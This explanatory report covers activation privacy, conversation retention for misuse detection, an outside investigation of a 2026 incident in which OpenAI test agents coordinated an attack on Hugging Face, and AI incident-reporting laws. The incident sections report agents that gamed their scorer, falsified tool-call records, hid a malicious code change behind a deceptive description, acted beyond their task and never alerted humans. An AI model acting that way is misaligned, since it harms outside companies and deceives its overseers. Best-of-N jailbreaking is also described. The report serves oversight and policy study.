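c = |h(s) − h(s′)| / (number of differing tokens)

For the pairs that were hardest to tell apart, this value shrank as prompts got longer. Exact recovery may therefore be less reliable for long conversations than for the short prompts in these experiments, especially if the operator stores the activations at low precision.

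*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a different search, tested on GPT-2. The method adjusts a vector until the model's activation matches the recorded one, then looks for the nearest real tokens. With 2,000 candidate tokens at each position, it recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token prompts exactly. With 10,000 candidates and more adjustment steps, it recovered 97.5 percent. The method was much slower than SIPIT, which recovered all the prompts in a direct comparison.

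The method's errors offer little privacy protection. Most involved common function words, while content words were recovered almost perfectly, and a text with a few wrong prepositions can still reveal a patient's diagnosis. The attacker can also detect failed recovery without knowing the original text, because a wrong token produces activations that don't match the recorded ones.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a company that stores or transmits activations is handling the user's text and should have the same data-protection obligations. This is not a legal ruling, but it has practical consequences for zero-retention contracts, under which OpenAI may still briefly hold encrypted keys and values. A leaked KV cache is one of the cases they have in mind. It makes sense to encrypt the cache and keep it only briefly, for the same reasons as with a transcript.

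A single score for a whole conversation is much safer to keep. If the score is just a yes or no, nobody can rebuild the conversation from it. It can still harm someone if it records that a named person probably asked for help with a weapon.

### Privacy against oversight

The strongest reason to keep conversations is to detect misuse that no single exchange reveals. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. If each variation has a 1 percent chance of success, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of 300 will succeed. A classifier that checks each exchange without keeping a record could not connect the attempts. The same problem arises when an attacker spreads a task across several accounts or uses a business customer's stolen credentials.

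Companies also need records to correct their own monitors. A reviewer who can't read a flagged conversation has difficulty telling a real attack from a false alarm. When an agent misbehaves, researchers can replay the run only if someone kept the text.

But some customers have legal duties that restrict who can read their data. Anthropic mentions privileged legal material and drug-safety reports. Banks and hospitals may have to notify their own customers and change contracts when another company starts holding their data. Stored conversations can also leak, and not storing them protects customers better than promising that employees won't read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve.

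In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to disagree on this question. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plans with Anthropic's 30-day data retention requirement for business customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic has since announced a scheme similar to OpenAI's. Both schemes let the customer control the stored conversations while the AI company's automated systems look for patterns across them.

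The schemes differ in what the AI company learns. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer receives the full alert and can share the conversation if it wants to appeal. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate.

These schemes protect conversations from the AI company's employees, but the company's software still has to read the text to check it. A customer has to trust that the software sends back only what the company says it does. The customer's staff may also be the wrong people to investigate an alert if one of them, or the customer's whole organization, is responsible for the misuse. OpenAI can't check an alert against the conversation unless the customer agrees, which makes false alarms harder to correct.

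Live probes avoid much of this conflict because they can score a run without anyone storing the text or the activations. Replaying a run requires both the transcript and the model's weights. If the only transcript is in a customer's cloud account and the AI company has the weights, neither can replay the run without the other's cooperation.

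## What could outside investigators see after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test communicated with one another without permission on a message board they had improvised inside the company's systems. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face a day later. When outside investigators began work on 29 July, the runs had ended and any unsaved activations were gone. The investigators received a huge amount of text but could not run the main model.

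### What OpenAI gave the investigators

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI gave them a copy of the main message board with about 1.2 million entries. The agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries, so the entries made up just over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI also provided about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and nine of its researchers spoke with the investigators in some depth.

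Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per million tokens, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators instead had GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, search the transcripts and summarise what it found. This used roughly $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI supplied for free.

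About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were other instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the rest were instances of an internal research model. METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

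Sol also made ordinary mistakes. One instance overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have caught it. If they had used another company's model, Sol would not have been reviewing the conduct of its own instances, but they would still have had to check for ordinary mistakes.

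### What the chains of thought revealed

The investigators concluded from the transcripts that the agents were mainly looking for information about the program that scored their answers, so that they could trick it. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. In July, OpenAI (2026) had instead described the models as trying to obtain solutions to the test.

Sol examined the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 percent as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 percent as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail and the two motives often overlapped.

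Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

Such a search can count only what the agents wrote down. If an agent's chain of thought never mentions alerting a human, the model may not have represented that option, or it may have represented it without writing about it. Natural language autoencoders detected suspicions of a test that Claude Opus 4.6 had not written down, so the transcripts alone can't show which happened.

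### How the investigators found that transcripts were missing

During the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack's steps. To check how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript.

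OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI had selected the transcripts with a simple search for agents that interacted with the main board.

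With the larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them. They matched six more to an agent but not to an action, and failed to match one. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. The sample alone doesn't quite support that conclusion, because one failure in 100 is compatible with up to about 5 percent of the activity being missing from the transcripts.

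The check worked because OpenAI provided two separate records of the same events. The investigators could not have measured how much was missing if they had only had the 285 transcripts. The additional data also changed their findings, since they learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some records of their own tool calls.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for places where an agent had learned the time, for instance by checking a clock, and estimated the times in between. When they hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it, the median error was about 12 seconds. But the known times were clustered, and in stretches with few of them an estimate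 could be wrong by hours. This uncertainty makes it harder to establish which agent influenced which.

### Missing and false entries

Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some ended early, and others had gaps because the isolated computer that ran the agent's tools had been reset. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main board between 7 and 13 July.

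The copy of the board may have had gaps too. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that hosted the board. The investigators could not rule out that agents had altered the entries, though they think this is unlikely. Some agents had also exchanged information elsewhere.

OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July, when it rebuilt the affected system after an outage. According to OpenAI, staff who investigated an alert on 27 June had already connected it to agents using the system as an improvised message board. But when OpenAI rebuilt the system, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not realise that the board existed or how significant the communication was. OpenAI says it preserved the old system's storage, so the earlier messages may still exist. METR's report does not mention receiving them, and the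 investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

In at least 96 of the surviving transcripts, or about 7 percent, agents had tampered with the record of a tool call so that it did not match what had happened on the computer. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, which is partly to be expected because clumsy falsifications are the easiest to find. The agents wrote that they wanted to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts.

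The investigators also looked for evidence that agents had manipulated their own chains of thought to fool the scorer, and found none. One agent's chain of thought included the question of whether its thoughts were logged at all. The chains of thought were therefore probably more reliable than the tool records in this case, but agents that expected someone to read their reasoning might behave differently.

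These defects would affect a replay less than one might expect. When an agent falsified a tool's result, the model then read the false result. A replay with that text should reproduce the model's activations, even though the transcript misdescribes what the computer did.

Something similar may be true after a reset, because a reset also returned the agent to an earlier point in its context. One agent later found messages on the board that it had no memory of sending. Nobody can replay the lost part of the run without its text, but the model didn't have that text after the reset either, so a replay of the rest could still be accurate.

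### The locked research model

METR's findings come from transcripts, board messages and conversations with staff, and its report does not mention activations or probes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's own review as covering chains of thought, actions and final outputs, which are all text or records of behaviour. Someone at OpenAI may still have examined activations.

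The investigators could not have taken new readings from the main model. In an update on 28 July, the day before they arrived, OpenAI wrote that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either. The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but it accounted for only a small share of the agents in the attack.

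In its account of 26 August, OpenAI says it had quarantined the model's weights, which implies that it had not deleted them. It could therefore still unlock the weights and replay the recorded runs.

### Who set the terms

OpenAI set the period for the investigation, which METR's report gives as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026), give the start as 7 July, and nearly all the data came from that date or later. With either start date, the investigation did not cover the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

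The agreement listed seven questions, on topics such as the agents' reasoning, collaboration and attempts at concealment. It did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from raw chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

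Critics called the terms too restrictive because the team was small, the dates and questions were narrow, and OpenAI controlled what the public could read. They also pointed out that future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. METR partly acknowledges this problem. The investigators knew that their conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions.

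In its report, which came out before this criticism, METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations and praised OpenAI for bringing in researchers while the company's own investigation was still under way. OpenAI also provided much more data after the investigators showed that their transcripts were incomplete, which is some evidence that the invitation was not only for publicity. The case is a good precedent for early access to transcripts. But it is a poor precedent for independence, because OpenAI decided what the investigation was about and the additional data did not widen the questions.

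### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, a day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate serious incidents involving AI agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access that METR considered necessary. The table compares that access with what OpenAI gave the investigators.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had |
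|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps, and no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
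| For deeper investigations, remove parts of the training data and measure the effect | Outside the agreed scope |

METR acknowledged in the proposal that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The investigators' six days on site fit the narrower kind. They got most of the information they needed to describe the behaviour, but very little of what finding its cause required.

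OpenAI itself investigated the cause. It reports that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. It believes this behaviour began when the model generalised from training in which agents were supposed to work together. It also reports that attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task increased during training, and that training sometimes rewarded these attempts. These findings are plausible, but the outside investigators did not check them and did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

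According to The Decoder, METR asked in its proposal for access to run the main model, which is different from reading its activations. With that access, the investigators could have put the model in similar situations and counted how often it misbehaved. They would have needed further access to find out what the model represented during the original runs.

### What a replay could have answered

OpenAI could have replayed the recorded runs without giving the model another chance to attack anything, because a replay doesn't carry out tool calls. The risk of another escape is therefore a strong reason not to run the model as an agent, but a much weaker reason not to replay its transcripts. Decrypting the weights would still create some risk of theft, so OpenAI would have to use a well-protected machine.

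The most useful readings would concern deception. The investigators' searches found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by humans, but those searches relied on Sol's interpretation of the text. Researchers could apply a deception probe to the tokens where the agent wrote the harmless-sounding description of its malicious code, and compare the scores with those from agents that described their code honestly. If the probe also gave high scores at many places where the chain of thought did not mention deception, the text searches probably missed something.

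Replays could also help show whether the agents represented the attack as real. Some agents thought that Hugging Face might host part of the test. The investigators found no agent that concluded in writing that the attack was an intended part of its task, but agents may have represented this possibility without stating it. If so, the attack would be weaker evidence that the model was willing to harm an outside company.

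Some transcripts are directly relevant to how a model represents the end of its own run. Agents persuaded other agents near their computing limits to try experiments that could end the persuaded agents' runs or make them fail their tasks, so that the rest could learn from the results. One agent that agreed to give up its remaining budget wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Researchers had not designed these situations to test how a model responds to a shutdown, so the transcripts usefully complement Anthropic's staged replacements. OpenAI would need to build concept vectors for this model before it could examine those representations.

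Other runs would be much less informative. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators do not know why, and they did not examine how those transcripts ended. They saw no agents discussing a simultaneous stop. Unless something else in the text warned the agents, there is no reason to expect their last activations to represent the end of the run.

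Researchers could run a probe over all the transcripts, but they would have to use a natural language autoencoder sparingly. Explaining just 100 tokens from each of the 1,300 transcripts would produce about 65 million tokens of text.

A probe trained to distinguish agents that joined the attack from those that did not might only detect mentions of Hugging Face, so researchers would also need examples of agents using Hugging Face legitimately and of attacks on other targets.

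A replay could not show whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which was one of the questions in METR's proposal. Researchers would have to start new runs in a simulated environment to answer that. A replay through the final weights also could not explain how training produced the behaviour. If OpenAI had kept earlier versions of the weights, researchers could replay the same transcripts through each version and look for when a probe's reading changed, provided the probe worked on all of them.

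Outside investigators could choose the transcripts, tokens and probes, and OpenAI could run the replay itself and give them the scores. To check the results, the investigators could include transcripts for which they already knew what the probe should find, without telling OpenAI which ones.

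## What do laws and audit rules require developers to keep and show?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois requires a developer to record a model's activations or sets a general period for keeping its weights. These laws mostly concern event logs, safety documents and incident reports. But since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model's weights and to its internal state while it runs. This is much more access than METR received from OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

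### Event logs for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets separate duties for developers of finished products and developers of the models inside them. For example, a program that ranks job applicants is a high-risk AI system because the Act lists recruitment among the uses that can seriously harm people, while the language model it runs on is a general-purpose model.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works after its sale. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must at least record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't require companies to log probe scores or activations, though they could.

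Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period. The duty applies to whoever controls the logs, so a company that builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's API can't rely on OpenAI's own logs, which normally expire within 30 days.

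These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 73 covers serious incidents with high-risk systems. A provider must tell the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate. During the investigation, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause without first informing the authority. This restriction is the closest the Act comes to requiring developers to preserve a model after an incident. In practice, Article 73 won't apply until the new dates either, because the EU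 also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

### Incidents with general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their providers must evaluate the models, protect them against theft, and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for such models.

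The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025, is more specific. Signing is voluntary, and a provider can show compliance with the Act in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories promise to send a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They also promise to keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years.

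An incident report under the Code has to analyse the root cause. It should describe the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed. A developer can write all of this from a transcript. Activations might improve the analysis, but the Code doesn't require them.

The Code also requires signatories to give some outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of a model on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' chains of thought where these exist. That list does not include activations. For evaluations before release, the Code requires "adequate" access, and what is adequate depends on the evaluation, so an evaluator could argue for access to activations but couldn't insist on it.

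### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request the documents that providers of general-purpose models have to draw up, and any further information it needs to assess whether they comply. This could include activations or probe scores, if a developer has stored them. Providers can be fined for not responding, or for giving incomplete or misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

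The second step is an evaluation of the model itself. According to *Article 92* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the AI Office can do this if a provider's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, but it must first consult the board of national representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

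Article 92 doesn't mention weights or activations. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. It allows the Commission to request access to the weights and to the computers that host the model, as well as access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The regulation doesn't define "system state", but in a language model the phrase most naturally covers the activations and the KV cache. Inspecting it would then include using a probe, and modifying it would include steering.

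The access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have, as long as it suits the aims of the evaluation. The Commission can set a deadline and a minimum connection speed. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the Commission does with the model. This stops the provider from learning what the experts are testing, but it also removes a protection against misuse, so the experts have to commit to their own security protocols.

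When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR and other evaluators have learned much of what they know about AI companies through agreements with them, so some of the best-qualified candidates would have ties to declare. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude these candidates, but the provider can object.

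Under these powers, the Commission can inspect only what exists, and neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires a developer to keep weights, transcripts or activations in case of a future evaluation. Experts could replay the runs if the developer has kept the weights and the full text, but without the text they could only start new ones.

The other limit is that the Act's duties may not cover models a company hasn't released. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model. On this interpretation, the duties to document and report might not apply to it, although some of the attacking agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI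 had released.

### The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, and that month it used the first of its two powers, requesting information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an analysis by the lawyer Mätzler, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which may be the day the Commission confirmed them.

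One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models, among others, and covered security, outside evaluations, and how companies monitor models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews report as saying that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, and that legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to these incidents.

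The Commission sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that companies have to report such incidents and that both had done so. But she also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. She described a formal investigation only as a possibility.

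A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, a weakness of any reporting duty that Virkkunen's remarks point to. OpenAI took a week to connect the attack to Hugging Face.

### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no comparable federal law, so the main duties come from three states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

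These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* meets this requirement and also serves as its documentation under the EU's Code. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A company that removes confidential information from a document before publishing it must keep that information for five years. SB 53 has no similar rule for transcripts, activations or weights.

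A developer has to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
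- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it probably counts as a critical safety incident only if it meets the fourth description. Under that description, the deception would have to show a higher risk of a catastrophe, which is hard to establish from the text alone. White-box evidence could help, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to look for it.

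New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but sets a shorter normal reporting deadline of 72 hours.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties for large developers begin a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same date for audits.

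Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), which described the bill before it became law, reports that developers must keep full audit reports for as long as they deploy a model and for five years afterward, send copies to the two state authorities, and publish a redacted version.

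The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page mentions rules on access for auditors but not weights or activations. An auditor who checks compliance has to check whether the company does what its framework promises. If the framework promises probes against cyber misuse, the auditor would need evidence showing whether the probes run and how often they fail. That evidence could include scores and test results, but needing it doesn't clearly give the auditor a right to take new readings from the model.

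Two California bills introduced in 2025 also concerned audits. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Neither bill had created an audit duty like the one in Illinois by July 2026, when Levi and colleagues called Illinois the first state to have one.

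The table summarises these rules.

| Rule | Who is bound | What they must keep, report or open | To whom and by when | In force | Does it reach activations or weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Event logs | Keep for at least six months | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No duty to record or keep them |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Reports of serious incidents | National authority, within 2 to 15 days | In practice, from the same dates | Limits changes to the system during an investigation |
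| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Providers of models with systemic risk | Incident records and reports | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the Code; keep records for five years | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | No duty to record or keep them |
| AI Act, Article 91 | Providers of general-purpose models | Documents and further information | Commission, by the date in the request | Enforceable since August 2026 | Possibly, if recordings exist |
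| AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | Access to the model | Commission or its experts, by the date in the decision | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, both |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Incident reports; large developers also keep redacted information for five years | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Since January 2026 | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers | Incident reports | The state, within 72 hours | From January 2027 | No |
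| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers | Incident reports, annual audits, audit reports | Emergency management agency and attorney general; incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | The official summary doesn't mention them |

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, several American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. The accord is voluntary, so a company that signs it and then restricts its auditor doesn't break any law.

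Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and giving them access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment. These "embedded evaluators" could follow a model through training and internal use. Most outside tests used to start shortly before release, which is too late to detect a problem like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

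More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to control what they publish, disclose the terms of their access, and have no other significant business with the company they assess.

The negotiations that followed were partly about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators could reveal trade secrets or take them to a competitor. Anthropic told Reuters this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve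 whole reports but would redact confidential information.

Anthropic began first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and runs a joint business group with the firm. This arrangement doesn't meet the open letter's condition on other business.

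OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them pilot assessors, and their tasks differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines | Announced scale and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether monitoring would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training versions and monitoring records |
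| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and how well its monitors work | Versions from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site; approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | Problems during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own interpretability software |

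Goodfire's task is the only one of the four that OpenAI describes as analysing a model's internals. Goodfire will publish findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this arrangement to contract work. The arrangement makes the work less useful as a public check, however good the research is. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but argues that they don't meet Altman's promise.

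The assessors' access is narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

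Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the agreement. It should at least let readers learn what Apollo was unable to check, whereas readers of METR's risk report in May couldn't tell whether a company had withdrawn.

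Employees may still hesitate to speak. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

By December 2026, both companies had signed agreements, and METR had begun to receive its access at Anthropic. Most results were still to come. If Apollo started work when OpenAI announced the agreement, its four months will end in mid-March 2027.

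### A developer stops a model after a serious incident

Suppose a large American developer has signed the EU's Code and sells its model in Europe. At noon on Monday 1 February 2027, it discovers that agents running on the model have deceived its monitors and broken into another company's systems, causing serious damage. It ends the runs, withdraws the model and wants to know what to do with the weights.

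If the incident meets the states' definitions, New York and Illinois should receive reports by noon on Thursday 4 February. The Code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach ends on 6 February, and California's 15 days end on 16 February. If the agents had also seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, the first report under the Code would be due on 3 February. These deadlines leave little time for interpretability research, so the first reports would have to rely mainly on logs and transcripts.

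The developer may lock the weights away, because none of the laws above requires a company to keep offering a model after an incident. OpenAI locked its research model away in July. The Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds a likely infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. But if the Commission requests access under Article 92 and the developer refuses to unlock the weights, the developer could face a fine under Article 101.

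Ordinary rules of evidence forbid deleting the weights in this case. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence, and a court can punish it for failing to do so. After a serious break-in at another company, the developer would have trouble arguing that it didn't expect a lawsuit. SB 53 and the AI Act don't clearly forbid the deletion, because Article 73 will not yet apply and the model may not be part of a high-risk system anyway.

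California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted soon after the attack on Hugging Face. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. The suit relies on the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified.

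A court would still have to decide whether weights count as relevant evidence. The argument that they do is strong, because no one can replay the runs or test whether the model would behave the same way again without them. Keeping one copy costs little, so the developer would also find it hard to argue that doing so was an unreasonable burden.

The developer should therefore preserve the following and restrict who can change them:

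- the exact version of the weights, with the software needed to run it
- complete token records of the relevant runs, including system prompts, tool results and chains of thought
- the tools' own logs, the monitors' alerts and the records of who had access to what
- any probe scores and activations that it had already recorded

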